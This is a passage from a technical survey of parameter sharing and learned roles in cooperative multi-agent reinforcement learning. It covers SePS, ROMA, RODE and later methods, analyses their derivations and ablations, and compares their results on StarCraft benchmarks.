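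IDs raised the score on MMM2 from about 129 to 168, but made almost no difference in Fu and colleagues' results. This may be because Christianos and colleagues made sure that the fully shared network's observations did not reveal an agent's identity, so the IDs added information.

These reversals are hard to reconcile with a general claim that sharing is harmful. Sharing hurts when agents need different responses to the same observation, but it is very useful when they need the same skill, especially if rewards are rare. Both effects are strong in the sixteen-robot warehouse, where neither full sharing nor no sharing scored above about 1.

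The advantage of SePS also varies, and was clearest in the warehouses with eight and sixteen robots. With the blind particles, SePS was at most slightly better than separate networks, and on MMM2 its lead over a shared network with IDs was smaller than the variation between runs.

SePS used less computation than separate networks in every case. With 30 blind particles, training took almost half as long. With 200, training a network for each agent was infeasible, but SePS needed only four networks.

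### Choosing the number of groups

SePS needs a value for K, the number of clusters. With a single cluster, it is the same as full sharing. Christianos and colleagues tested several values in a warehouse with nine robots of three colours. Using fewer than three clusters lowered the returns, because robots of different colours then had to share a network. The returns changed little with more than three clusters.

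Choosing too many groups is therefore safer than choosing too few, but only within limits. If each agent has its own group, the agents share no parameters, an approach that failed in the larger warehouses.

A designer who knows the right K probably also knows which agents belong together, and then has little need for the encoder. Without such knowledge, a designer can try several values of K and keep the one with the lowest Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how spread out each cluster is with how far apart the clusters are. In the tested environments, this reliably gave the same groups an expert would have chosen.

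The grouping was less clear-cut in MMM2 than in the other tasks. The clusters matched the three unit types, but units of the same type also had different encodings because they start the battle in different positions. A finer clustering could have split the Marines by starting position.

### Agents that are identical at the start

SePS finds differences that designers have already built into the task. For example, red robots earn nothing for delivering blue shelves, and Medivacs cannot attack. The encoder identifies these differences from data, and the policies then learn to act on them. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that SePS has no solution for agents that have identical dynamics and rewards but should take on different roles, and they leave this case to future work.

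The XOR game, which rewards two agents only for choosing different actions, shows why. While both act at random, each agent receives a reward of 1 half the time, whichever action it picks. The decoder can predict both agents' rewards equally well without z, so the data doesn't distinguish the agents. If they then share one policy without IDs, their expected reward still can't exceed 1/2. The ten Marines in 10m_vs_11m pose the same difficulty for SePS, except that they start in different positions.

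K-means returns as many clusters as the designer specifies, so a designer could force it to split identical agents. The groups would then have separate networks and could learn different behaviour, but the split would be arbitrary, and the designer would have chosen the number of roles.

Christianos and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with trained policies. Once agents no longer act at random, how often an agent takes each action could reveal its role. The original objective treats this information as a constant and drops it. This would help only if the agents already behaved differently.

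They describe a second limit, which concerns timing. Agents may do the same job at the start of an episode and different jobs later. If random actions seldom lead to the later part, the sample will not show the difference, and SePS will put these agents in one group. They propose retraining the encoder on newer experience and regrouping the agents during training.

### Changing the network or the groups

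Li, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Parameter Sharing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AdaPS, which keeps the grouping stage but trains a single network and gives each group a fixed mask that switches off some of the network's units. For 30 blind particles in three colours, a separate network for each agent requires 30 times as many weights as one shared network. SePS requires three times as many, and AdaPS requires no more than the shared network.

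AdaPS performed roughly as well as separate networks on the blind-particle task and did best in foraging. SePS learned inefficiently in foraging, which Li and colleagues attribute to each of its K networks receiving only 1/K of the data. In their coloured warehouse, all methods except full sharing performed about equally, so separate networks do not always fail in that environment. AdaPS forms its groups once, before training, so it has both limits of SePS.

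*DyPS* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, reassigns agents to groups at the start of every training episode. It encodes each agent's recent history and each group's current policy, and another network uses both encodings to choose a group for the agent. This network learns to group agents by reinforcement learning, using the total reward of the episode.

Wang and colleagues tested DyPS on ride-hailing data from the Chinese city of Chengdu, with each agent dispatching the drivers in one square of a map. With 100 agents, those trained with DyPS served orders worth 713,520, compared with 556,320 for a shared network with IDs and slightly less, 545,300, for SePS. They suggest that the agents' roles changed during learning, so groups fixed in advance no longer fitted. Four groups worked best, one for each combination of many or few cars with many or few orders. However, the agents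 already differed before training because each square had its own supply and demand.

A New York bike-sharing simulation gives weaker support for regrouping. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping*, Nooshi and He (2025) report that full sharing met 43.8% of demand, separate networks 51.2%, SePS 64.8% and DyPS 69.1%. Their own method, which splits and merges groups, met 77.2%. But it still met 75.1% when they turned off splitting and merging, so most of its lead came from other parts of the design. They describe the results as preliminary.

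### Measuring differences during training

Regrouping requires a measure of how different two agents are. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the agents' policies. Their algorithm, MADPS, partly merges two agents' networks if the distance between their policies is below a threshold ε, and partly separates them if it is above 2ε. The factor of two prevents contradictions, because if agents A and C are each within ε of B, they can be up to 2ε apart. With a lower separation threshold, the algorithm could split A from C just after merging both with B.

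This measure can detect a division of labour only after the policies have begun to diverge. Agents that share all their weights and have no IDs are at distance zero from each other, so MADPS would never separate them.

A later paper from the same group, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also measures differences in how agents interact with the environment. It distinguishes five kinds of difference between agents:

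- what they observe;
- how the environment affects them;
- how they affect the environment;
- what earns them reward;
- how they act on a given observation.

For any of these, let Fᵢ(· | x) be the distribution of outcomes for agent i in situation x. The distance between agents i and j is

dᵢⱼ = ∫ D(Fᵢ(· | x), Fⱼ(· | x)) p(x) dx

where D is again a distance between two distributions and p(x) is how often the situation occurs. To cover the first four kinds at once, the paper trains a network to predict an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its current state and action. This is close to what SePS does, but the data come from the agents' current policies and not from random actions.

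The resulting algorithm, HetDPS, regularly recalculates these distances during training and regroups the agents, using a clustering method that does not need a preset number of groups. It then matches the new groups to the old ones so that agents keep as much of their training as possible. When a group splits, the new group starts with a copy of an existing network, and when groups join, HetDPS combines their networks. In the experiments, it matched or beat the other sharing methods on every task while using the same settings for all of them. However, it trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 99% for SePS, and comparing every pair of agents takes a lot of computation in large teams.

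The groups depended on the task as well as the agents' unit types. MMM and MMM2 give the player the same ten units, but MMM is easier. The measured differences between agents closely matched the three unit types on MMM2, but often did not on MMM, where the units tended towards similar policies. Differences between unit types therefore matter for sharing only to the extent that the task makes use of them.

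HetDPS also found differences between agents on StarCraft maps where all units are of the same type, the case that SePS left open. Hu and colleagues interpret these differences as a division of roles that emerges from interaction with the environment, and they say this division explains the performance gap between HetDPS and full sharing on these maps. But units at the front and back of a formation have different experiences even if they follow the same policy, and the measured distance may reflect this instead. The paper also notes that, when HetDPS estimates distances from data alone, even identical agents can receive slightly different encodings.

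Either effect could break the symmetry. Once two identical Marines fall into different groups, they have separate networks and can start to behave differently. A large distance does not show that they have specialised, because the team might lose no reward if the two Marines exchanged jobs midway through a battle.

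## ROMA: policies conditioned on a learned role

SePS and its successors select which agents share a network. ROMA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses one set of networks for the whole team. Part of each agent's policy depends on a *role*, which the agent recalculates from its current observation at every step. Two Marines can therefore have similar roles at the start of a battle and different ones later, while still sharing the same networks.

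Engineers had long used roles to design multi-agent systems, but they defined the roles and their duties by hand. Wang and colleagues wanted agents to learn roles through training instead. These roles were meant to be identifiable from an agent's behaviour, specialised in parts of the task, able to change with the situation, and varied enough to cover the whole task.

### From observation to action

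At each step, every agent goes through the same procedure:

1. A *role encoder* receives the agent's observation oᵢ and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over three numbers.
2. The agent draws its role ρᵢ from this distribution. A role is a point in three-dimensional space, without a label such as "healer".
3. A hypernetwork, which the paper calls the role decoder, turns ρᵢ into the weights of the last layer of the agent's value network.
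4. The value network passes the observation through a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer of 64 units and the generated last layer. It outputs one score per action, and outside of random exploration the agent takes the action with the highest score.

During training, QMIX's mixing network combines the agents' scores into an estimate of the team's value, Q_tot.

Only the last layer varies with the role, and agents share all the earlier layers. On 10m_vs_11m, a Marine has 17 actions: four moves, stopping, doing nothing and attacking any of eleven enemies. The hypernetwork computes all 1,105 weights of the Marine's last layer from the three numbers of its role. Agents with nearly identical roles get nearly identical last layers, so what one learns carries over to the others, while agents with distant roles can have quite different last layers.

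The main training signal is the usual one for value-based methods, the temporal-difference error:

L_TD = [r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′) − Q_tot(s, a)]²

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the current estimate of the team's value and the reward r the team just received plus the discounted estimate for the best joint action in the next state. The gradient of this error flows back through the mixing network and the value network into the hypernetwork and the role encoder, so in principle the team reward alone could shape the roles.

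Wang and colleagues argue that conditioning a policy on a role does not automatically make the roles varied or identifiable. They therefore add an identifiability loss L_I and a specialisation loss L_D:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

A grid search gave λ_I = 0.0001 and λ_D = 0.01, which they used in all experiments.

### Tying an agent's role to its past

The identifiability loss starts from the mutual information between an agent's role and its history τᵢ of earlier observations and actions, given the current observation:

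I(ρᵢ; τᵢ | oᵢ) = H(ρᵢ | oᵢ) − H(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. The difference is large if an agent in a given situation could have many roles, but its history reveals which one it has.

Computing this quantity requires the true distribution of roles given histories, which is unavailable. A further network, the *trajectory encoder*, supplies an estimate q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ). For any q, the mutual information splits into two parts:

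I(ρᵢ; τᵢ | oᵢ) = E[log(q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ) / p(ρᵢ | oᵢ))] + E[D_KL(p(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ) ‖ q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the whole. ROMA raises this bound by minimising

L_I = E[CE(p(ρᵢ | oᵢ), q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ)) − H(ρᵢ | oᵢ)]

where CE is the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy minus entropy is again a KL divergence, so the loss is simply E[D_KL(p(ρᵢ | oᵢ) ‖ q(ρᵢ | τᵢ, oᵢ))]. It is small when someone who knows what the agent has done so far could predict its role.

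This derivation has a problem. The role encoder uses only the current observation and, as stated in the paper's appendix, the role is independent of the history once that observation is known. The mutual information is therefore exactly zero whatever the weights are, so training can only reduce the mismatch between the two networks' distributions. The loss would reach its minimum of zero even if the encoder always gave every agent the same role distribution, so it does not guarantee varied roles. In practice, the loss probably discourages roles from changing in ways that cannot be predicted from the agent's past.

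Standard role-based methods infer roles from agents' past behaviour. A later paper, *R3DM* (2025), gives the example of two firefighting drones, which these methods fail to spread out effectively as a result. *R3DM* therefore links roles to future behaviour. It derives provisional roles from past trajectories, then uses a learned model of the environment to reward agents when their different roles lead to different futures. This raised win rates on StarCraft maps by up to 20% over earlier methods.

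### Comparing pairs of agents

The specialisation loss rests on a simple idea about teams that divide their work: any two agents either have similar roles or behave differently. One way to give agents i and j similar roles is to make agent j's history a good predictor of agent i's role, which means raising I(ρᵢ; τⱼ | oⱼ). Doing this for every pair would give the whole team one role. Wang and colleagues therefore train another network to output a dissimilarity d(τᵢ, τⱼ) between two histories, and they require of every pair that

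I(ρᵢ; τⱼ | oⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > U

where U is a threshold. Among the solutions that meet this condition, they look for one with as few non-zero dissimilarities as possible. Neural networks cannot easily optimise a count, so the trainable version replaces it with a smooth penalty:

L_D = E[‖D‖_F − Σᵢ≠ⱼ min{log q(ρᵢ | τⱼ, oⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ), U}]

Here D is the table of all dissimilarities, and ‖D‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares. (The derivation contains the logarithm, but the final formula in the paper omits it. The loss pushes in the same direction either way.)

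A Medivac's role, for example, is hard to predict from a Marine's history, so log q is low and the pair falls short of U. Training can close the gap by making the two roles more similar or by raising d. If the team gets more reward when the two units behave differently, the temporal-difference error keeps their roles from merging, and d grows instead. When two Marines do the same job, the error doesn't keep their roles apart, so the roles can converge while d stays small. Once a pair reaches U, the minimum is constant and no longer affects their roles.

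The penalty on D favours a small number of groups. Suppose dissimilarity is 1 between agents in different groups and 0 within a group. For ten agents, ‖D‖_F is √90 ≈ 9.5 if they are all different, √50 ≈ 7.1 if they form two groups of five, and √18 ≈ 4.2 if one agent differs from the other nine.

Neither loss contains a term that pushes two agents' roles apart. The specialisation loss either makes roles more similar or leaves them unchanged, and the identifiability loss compares an agent only with its own past. ROMA therefore differs from methods with a diversity bonus, which reward agents directly for being different. Its losses can sort and preserve differences between agents, but those differences have to come from another source.

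### Where the first difference comes from

All agents use the same role encoder, hypernetwork and value network, so they can behave differently only because of their inputs or the random draws. An agent ID in the input would be enough to distinguish them. The formula for the role encoder takes only the observation as input, and the appendix, which describes the layers in detail, does not mention an ID. But an ID may still have entered ROMA's inputs as part of the standard setup, because the appendix also describes the value and mixing networks as having the same settings as QMIX, and *QMIX* (2018) appends an ID to each agent's observation because the agents share parameters.

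If the agents were given no ID, ROMA is a more elaborate form of full parameter sharing. Two agents with the same history take each action with the same probability, so their behavioural diversity is zero, even if their roles differ widely during a battle. A large enough ordinary network could represent nearly the same behaviour, so ROMA's contribution would be to make that behaviour easier to learn.

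Because roles are drawn at random, agents with identical observations sometimes act differently. Wang and colleagues keep the variance of the role distributions at 0.1 or above (a standard deviation of at least 0.32), so the noise never disappears. But each agent draws its role independently and draws a new one at every step. In the XOR game, which rewards two agents only for choosing different actions, the agents would therefore randomize independently of each other. Without IDs, ROMA could not exceed the limit of 1/2 that applies to any single policy.

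In StarCraft, most of the differences must therefore come from the observations, which Samvelyan and colleagues describe as containing the distance, relative position, health and type of each unit in view. In *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight environment modelled on SMAC, each agent also observes its own health and, on maps with several unit types, a one-hot vector for its own type. A role encoder with that input can distinguish a Medivac from a Marine before the battle begins.

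Starting positions provide almost as much information. *SMACv2* points out that in the original SMAC, the units' types and starting positions are the same in every episode. A Marine's surroundings at the first step therefore reveal which of the ten Marines it is, even without an ID. *SMACv2* also describes policies that received only the agent's ID and the number of steps elapsed. These policies cannot react to anything in the battle, but on some maps they did as well as policies with full observations, and a version trained with QMIX did well even on MMM2. On such maps, a separate fixed script for each agent can perform well, which makes SMAC a weak test of whether agents need roles that adapt.

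### Roles within a battle

Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six SMAC maps and three new ones, with five random seeds per experiment. They compared it with QMIX and four other algorithms, including MAVEN, which uses a similar mutual-information objective to encourage exploration. ROMA substantially outperformed all five, both on maps with mixed units and on maps with identical ones, and its lead tended to grow with the number of agents.

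Wang and colleagues note with their code that they used an old version of SMAC for ROMA and the other algorithms, and that the latest version gives different results. Later studies have compared role-based methods with better-tuned baselines, so ROMA's lead in 2020 is not a good guide to how it ranks now. The experiments are still useful for understanding the roles themselves.

Because a role has only three numbers, it can be plotted directly. These are the patterns in one battle on 10m_vs_11m, the map with ten identical Marines:

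| Step | What the roles follow | What the Marines do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position | Spread into a concave arc, so that as many as possible can shoot at the enemy's front line |
| 8 | Remaining health | The healthiest move forward and draw fire, while the others move back and shoot from a distance |
| 19 | Health and position | Protect units that are close to death and take turns firing |
| 27 | Remaining health | The healthiest Marine advances towards the enemy to shield the injured ones |

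Dead Marines also form a cluster, which grows during the battle. This cluster is not a role in any useful sense, because a dead unit has no choice of action.

The rest of the pattern is a real division of labour at each moment. Ten identical units do different things, the differences make tactical sense, and which differences matter changes during the battle. The roles at the first step gradually came to follow the Marines' relative positions during training, and the win rate rose at the same time.

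But this is not specialisation in the strict sense, because each Marine's job depends on its current circumstances and does not last. The Marine that shields the others at step 27 does so because it is the healthiest. If another Marine had been healthier, that one would presumably have gone forward instead.

On two of the new maps, the team comes closer to dividing work between particular agents of the same type. In one, six Stalkers and four Zealots face thirty Zerglings and ten Banelings, which explode and damage everything nearby. The team learned to send Zealots 9 and 7 forward one at a time to set off the Banelings while the other units kept away. When Zealot 9 advanced, its role was far from the others'. In the other map, six Zerglings and four Banelings fight an identical team. Zerglings 4 and 5 joined the Banelings in the main attack, while Zerglings 6 to 9 hid until the explosions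 were over and then killed the remaining enemies.

These units have the same abilities but do different work, so unit type cannot explain the split. Position still might, since *SMACv2*'s point about constant starting positions applies here too, and the Zealot nearest the enemy may simply have been the obvious one to sacrifice. The snapshots show that roles and behaviour vary together, but not that the roles cause the behaviour to differ. A direct test would swap two agents' roles mid-battle, leave their observations unchanged, and check whether they swapped jobs and whether the team won less often.

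### Unit types on MMM2

On MMM2, where the team has three types of unit, Wang and colleagues plotted the roles at three points in training, each time using the first step of the battle. At the start of training, the roles were random. After 6 million steps, the Medivac's role had moved away from the others, and the team had begun to win. The Marauders' and Marines' roles then separated as well, and the win rate kept rising until about 10 million steps.

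The learned dissimilarity d follows the same grouping. Scaled between 0 and 1, it averaged 0.956 between agents of different types and 0.078 between agents of the same type. Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold on d could decide when a behaviour counts as a separate role, and by that standard the seven Marines on MMM2 would share one role.

The gap between 0.956 and 0.078 is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks, because d is not an independent measure of behaviour. Training raises d for any pair whose roles are too different to satisfy the threshold U, so a high d partly reflects the difference in roles. The inputs to d also include the agents' past observations, and if these contain the agents' own types, the network can distinguish a Marine from a Medivac regardless of what either did.

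Rediscovering unit types is a modest achievement. SePS recovered the same three groups on this map from random actions, before policy training began, and the game's design largely determines what the Medivac does in battle. The separation of Marauders from Marines is somewhat more informative, because both types shoot and the team could have used them in the same way. Hu and colleagues found that these same unit types often drifted towards similar policies on the easier map MMM. A difference between Marauders and Marines on MMM2 may therefore reflect a tactic that the harder battle requires, but the figures do not rule out the simpler possibility that the encoder responds to a type label in its input.

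### Removing the two losses

Wang and colleagues compared several variants of ROMA to test how it performs without its added losses. They used MMM2, 10m_vs_11m and one of their new maps, where ten Zerglings and five Banelings fight a team of Stalkers and Zealots.

| Variant | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROMA without either loss | Keeps the role encoder and hypernetwork, and trains them on the team reward alone | Worse than QMIX on two of the three maps, and not a single win on MMM2 |
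| ROMA with only the identifiability loss | Drops the comparison between pairs of agents | Only slightly better than with neither loss |
| ROMA with only the specialisation loss | Drops the link between an agent's role and its own past | Accounts for more of the improvement |
| QMIX with a larger network | Has about as many weights as ROMA | Does not match ROMA |
| QMIX without sharing | Gives each agent its own network | Learns more slowly than ordinary QMIX |

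ROMA also outperformed the larger QMIX network, so its advantage did not come only from having more weights. The identifiability loss had a weak effect, which fits the derivation above, where the loss cannot increase the mutual information it was designed to increase. It did make training more stable, for instance on 10m_vs_11m.

The variant in the first row, which lacks the losses, had everything it needed to represent roles, and the gradient of the team's reward reached every part of it. It still learned less than an ordinary shared network on two maps, so in this architecture the team reward did not produce useful roles on its own. The roles were organised by a loss that Wang and colleagues wrote for that purpose, although they did not specify what any role should be. Whether such roles are "emergent", the word used in the paper's title, depends on how much help from the designer the word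 allows.

Reward alone can produce some division of labour on these maps. Wang and colleagues describe gradually specialised roles as "indispensable" to the team's improvement, citing the variant that never won on MMM2. But in the 2019 results of Samvelyan and colleagues, QMIX, trained without any role losses, won most of its battles on that map. Since a Medivac can only heal, those winning teams had at least the basic division between healing and shooting.

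The unregularised architecture never won on a map where the simpler QMIX can win, which suggests that it had trouble learning anything. Noise in the roles is one plausible reason. Roles are sampled anew at every step and the hypernetwork turns each one into more than a thousand weights, so the last layer of the value network keeps changing, which makes the network hard to train. The added losses may have helped mainly by making the roles more orderly, so that agents in similar situations received similar weights. That would improve the win rate even if specialisation contributed little.

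Two further variants would help to separate these explanations. The first would drop both losses and the random draw, making the role a fixed function of the observation. If it matched QMIX, noise was the likely cause. The second would keep the draw but replace the two losses with a plain penalty on abrupt role changes. If it recovered most of ROMA's advantage, the comparison between pairs of agents would matter less than the 2020 ablation suggests.

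## RODE: roles as restricted sets of actions

ROMA learns its roles and the team's tactics at the same time. *RODE*, a successor with the same first author, settles the roles early in training. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue that learning roles from scratch may be no easier than learning without them, because finding a good division of the task means searching the same enormous space of joint behaviour. They shrink that space by limiting what each role can do. In their football example, an attacking player without the ball only needs to explore how to move or sprint. A role in RODE is a subset of the available actions, together with a policy for choosing among them.

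### Grouping actions by their effects

RODE finds the subsets as follows:

1. Every role starts with the full set of actions, and the agents play for 50,000 steps to collect data.
2. An *action encoder* turns each action a into a vector z_a of 20 numbers.
3. A prediction network receives z_a, the agent's observation and the other agents' actions. It predicts the agent's next observation oᵢ′ and the team's reward r.
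4. The k-means algorithm groups the action vectors into k clusters, and each cluster becomes one role's action set. Outliers go into every set, so that no role ends up with a single action.
5. The sets stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts about 2 million steps.

The encoder and the prediction network learn together by minimising

L = E[Σᵢ ‖ôᵢ − oᵢ′‖² + 10 Σᵢ (r̂ᵢ − r)²]

where ôᵢ and r̂ᵢ are the predictions made for agent i. The vector z_a is the network's main clue to what the agent did, so actions with different consequences need different vectors, while actions with the same consequences can have nearly the same one.

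RODE clusters actions, whereas SePS, which also trains a predictor and then runs k-means, clusters agents to determine which of them share a network. On the corridor map, where six Zealots face twenty-four identical Zerglings, RODE found three groups of actions: moves towards the enemy (north and east), moves away from it (south and west), and attacks. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has both Stalkers and Zealots, it separated attacks on Stalkers from attacks on Zealots.

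### Choosing a role, then an action

A *role selector*, which all agents share, gives each agent a role every c steps, where c is 5 on most maps. The selector summarises the agent's history as a vector and scores each role by the inner product of this vector and the role's vector. A role's vector is the average of the vectors of the actions in its set. The agent takes the role with the highest score, and for the next c steps that role's own policy scores only the actions in the role's set, in the same way.

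Suppose a Marine has six actions, and the encoder has given them these vectors (the numbers are invented, and real vectors are longer):

| Action | Vector | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Move north | (0.9, 0.1) | Move |
| Move east | (1.1, 0.1) | Move |
| Move south | (0.9, −0.1) | Move |
| Move west | (1.1, −0.1) | Move |
| Attack enemy 1 | (0.1, 0.9) | Attack |
| Attack enemy 2 | (−0.1, 1.1) | Attack |

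The average is (1, 0) for the Move role and (0, 1) for the Attack role. If the selector summarises the Marine's history as (0.2, 0.7), Move scores 0.2 and Attack scores 0.7, so the Marine attacks for five steps. At the first step, the Attack policy might produce the vector (0.3, 0.6). Enemy 1 then scores 0.57 and enemy 2 scores 0.63, so the Marine shoots at enemy 2.

Without roles, the Marine has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences of five actions. With roles, it has 4⁵ + 2⁵ = 1,056. For a team of six Marines, roles reduce the number of joint sequences by a factor of about 160,000. The restriction excludes sequences that mix moves and attacks within a five-step block, so it helps only if the team can do without them.

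Choosing roles is also a much smaller problem than choosing actions. On the corridor map, six Zealots with 30 actions each have 30⁶ = 729 million joint actions at every step. With three roles, they have 3⁶ = 729 joint role assignments, and they choose one only every fifth step.

RODE trains both levels on the team reward, using a separate QMIX mixing network for each. The selector learns from the total reward over each block of steps, and the role policies learn from the reward at every step. Wang and colleagues added the selector's mixing network because agents choose their roles simultaneously, and without coordination they might all decide to attack the same type of enemy.

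The selector is a deterministic function of an agent's history, so in RODE, as in ROMA, the first difference between agents must come from their inputs.

### Results and ablations

Wang and colleagues tested RODE on all 14 SMAC maps with eight random seeds. After 2 million steps, RODE had the highest median win rate on 10 maps, by at least one battle in 32. It led on all nine maps classed as hard or super hard. Its largest leads over QMIX, ROMA and the other baselines came on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z, the three maps that require the most exploration. On the five easy maps, RODE typically needed more training than the baselines.

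On those same three difficult maps, Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-networks in place of action vectors | Close to full RODE |
| Every role has all the actions | Clearly worse than RODE |
| Every role has all the actions, with ordinary Q-networks | About the same as QMIX |
| Every role has a random subset of the actions | No better than QMIX |

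A hierarchy of roles and a smaller choice of actions therefore help little unless the actions in each set have similar effects.

A likely reason is that such sets make exploration more purposeful. An agent that picks among four directions at random tends to stay near its starting point, whereas one confined to north and east for five steps moves away from it. This matters on corridor, where the Zealots have to reach the edges of the map or the choke point before they fight, so that the Zerglings cannot surround them. Earlier algorithms learned only to damage nearby enemies, which earns some reward but loses the battle. During RODE's training, the agents used the two movement roles increasingly often at first, then less as their tactics settled, as one would expect if these roles mainly served exploration.

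A replay from corridor shows the roles after training. All six Zealots begin in the same movement role and head for the edges. One then draws off most of the Zerglings and dies, while its teammates defeat the smaller group that remains. When the larger group arrives, the survivors alternate between retreating and attacking, which lures a few enemies at a time. The use of a decoy is a division of labour, but otherwise the roles differ between phases of the battle at least as much as between agents. Nothing in the replay indicates that the decoy was a specialist, and it may have taken that part only because of its position.

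### Transfer to larger teams

Role policies use each action's vector to score it, so they can handle actions that did not exist during training. Wang and colleagues trained a team on corridor for 5 million steps and then moved it to similar maps with more Zealots and more Zerglings. Each additional enemy adds an attack action. RODE collects some data on the new map and finds the old actions whose effects are similar to the new action's. It then gives the new action the average of their vectors and adds it to their roles. Each agent observes only its nearest 5 allies and 24 enemies, which keeps the observations the same length.

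The team still won about half its battles with three times as many agents as in training, without further training of its policies. An ordinary Q-network has one output per action, so it could not choose the new actions at all. But each new action on the larger maps is just an attack on another Zergling, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that need a new kind of role.

### What the designer fixes

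The designer defines a role as a set of actions with similar effects, where an effect is a change in the next observation and the reward. The designer also sets the number of roles, using knowledge of the task. Wang and colleagues used three roles on maps where all enemies are of one type, five where the types are mixed, and two where there is only one enemy. They suggest that a more advanced clustering method could make this setting unnecessary.

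The designer also chooses the clustering step and the role interval. The interval significantly affected performance, and five or seven steps usually worked well. RODE fixes the action sets after 50,000 steps and never revises them, which is risky because an action that is useful only late in a battle may show little effect in early play.

RODE then groups actions based on data and uses the team reward to learn which agent takes which role, when it switches, and what it does within the role. On corridor, it learned a retreating role that was not specified in advance. ROMA leaves more to learning because it does not fix the number of roles, but it relies on two additional losses to organise them.

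### Better-tuned methods without roles

Soon after RODE appeared, two groups found that simpler methods did far better on SMAC than earlier comparisons had suggested. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept QMIX's basic design but changed how it was trained. Among other changes, they replaced the RMSProp optimiser with Adam, lengthened the period of random exploration, used learning targets computed over several future steps, and widened the network on one map. With settings tuned for each map, QMIX's best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z and from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Changing the optimiser was enough to produce the whole rise on corridor.

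*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tested MAPPO and compared its results with RODE's published ones. MAPPO uses PPO to train one shared policy, along with a value network that receives information about the whole battle during training. The table gives median win rates in percent on six maps. For Hu and colleagues, it uses the results with nearly uniform settings across maps, which are a fairer test than results tuned for each map.

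| Map | RODE | MAPPO, same number of steps as RODE | MAPPO, up to 10 million steps | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | QMIX, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 97 | 75 | 84 | 83 | 75 |
| corridor | 66 | 94 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 78 | 78 | 88 | 9 | 84 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 97 | 94 | 94 | 39 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 90 | 52 | 91 | 88 | 100 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 79 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Yu and colleagues report that MAPPO did about as well as RODE or better on 10 of the 14 maps after equal training, and on nearly all of them after longer training. A team can therefore win these battles without explicit roles, and RODE's lead in 2020 owed much to weak baselines. RODE's design may even explain its low score on 3s_vs_5z. On that map, three Stalkers have to alternate between retreating from five Zealots and shooting at them, which is awkward for an agent that keeps to one kind of action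 for several steps.

After equal training, however, RODE was well ahead of MAPPO on MMM2 and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so grouping actions may reduce the experience needed even where it does not raise the final win rate. Wang and colleagues trained RODE with RMSProp, and it might have gained from the same tuning as QMIX, but Hu and colleagues did not include it in their re-test.

None of these figures is precise enough to rank the methods closely. RODE's win rate on 6h_vs_8z has a standard deviation of 37 points across seeds, and two careful groups obtained 9% and 84% for QMIX on that map. With the same amount of training, MAPPO's score on 3s5z_vs_3s6z falls from 75% to 19% when its value network receives some redundant information. *R3DM* warns that results do not carry over between versions of SMAC, so any comparison with copied figures could err in either direction.

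### How much the original maps demand

A high win rate on SMAC is also weak evidence that roles respond to events, because the time-based policies in *SMACv2* succeeded with only an agent ID and the time step as input. The value estimates of a trained QMIX team were also largely predictable from the time step, with errors of 5–10% of the mean value for most of a battle. A role selector could therefore learn to switch roles at a set time, and the switch would look like a reaction to the enemy. RODE's selector has a recurrent layer, which can keep track of elapsed time. It did better than a selector that used only the current observation, but tracking time and retaining information about earlier events in the battle could equally explain this.

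The criticism applies less clearly to RODE's best results. *SMACv2* lists only four maps on which the time-based policies learned nothing useful: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. RODE had its largest leads on the last three. Those maps may still not require agents to react. If a battle always unfolds in the same way, some fixed sequence of actions wins it, but training may fail to find that sequence on a map that is hard to explore.

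The SMACv2 benchmark removes the shortcut by randomizing unit types and starting positions in every battle. The time-based policies failed on all its maps. After 10 million training steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against teams of equal size and very few against larger teams, which leaves room for a role method to do better.

### Role discovery since 2025

R3DM, which rewards agents when different roles lead to different futures, is one of the methods evaluated on this test. The R3DM paper criticises RODE for tying each role to a static set of actions. In R3DM, roles instead influence the choice among all actions. On SMACv2, it had higher win rates than QMIX and several role and diversity methods on three maps: five against five with Zerg units, and ten against eleven with Protoss and with Zerg. In the other five-against-five battles, it only matched ACORM, the role method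 it builds on. All the algorithms made little progress against larger enemy teams, where R3DM's advantage was marginal. The comparison did not include MAPPO.

The designer still has to set the number of roles in R3DM, but the number seems to matter little. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, final win rates were statistically indistinguishable for any number from two to eight, though learning was fastest with three. If the task divided naturally into a certain number of jobs, too few roles would probably hurt performance, as too few groups did for SePS in the coloured warehouse.

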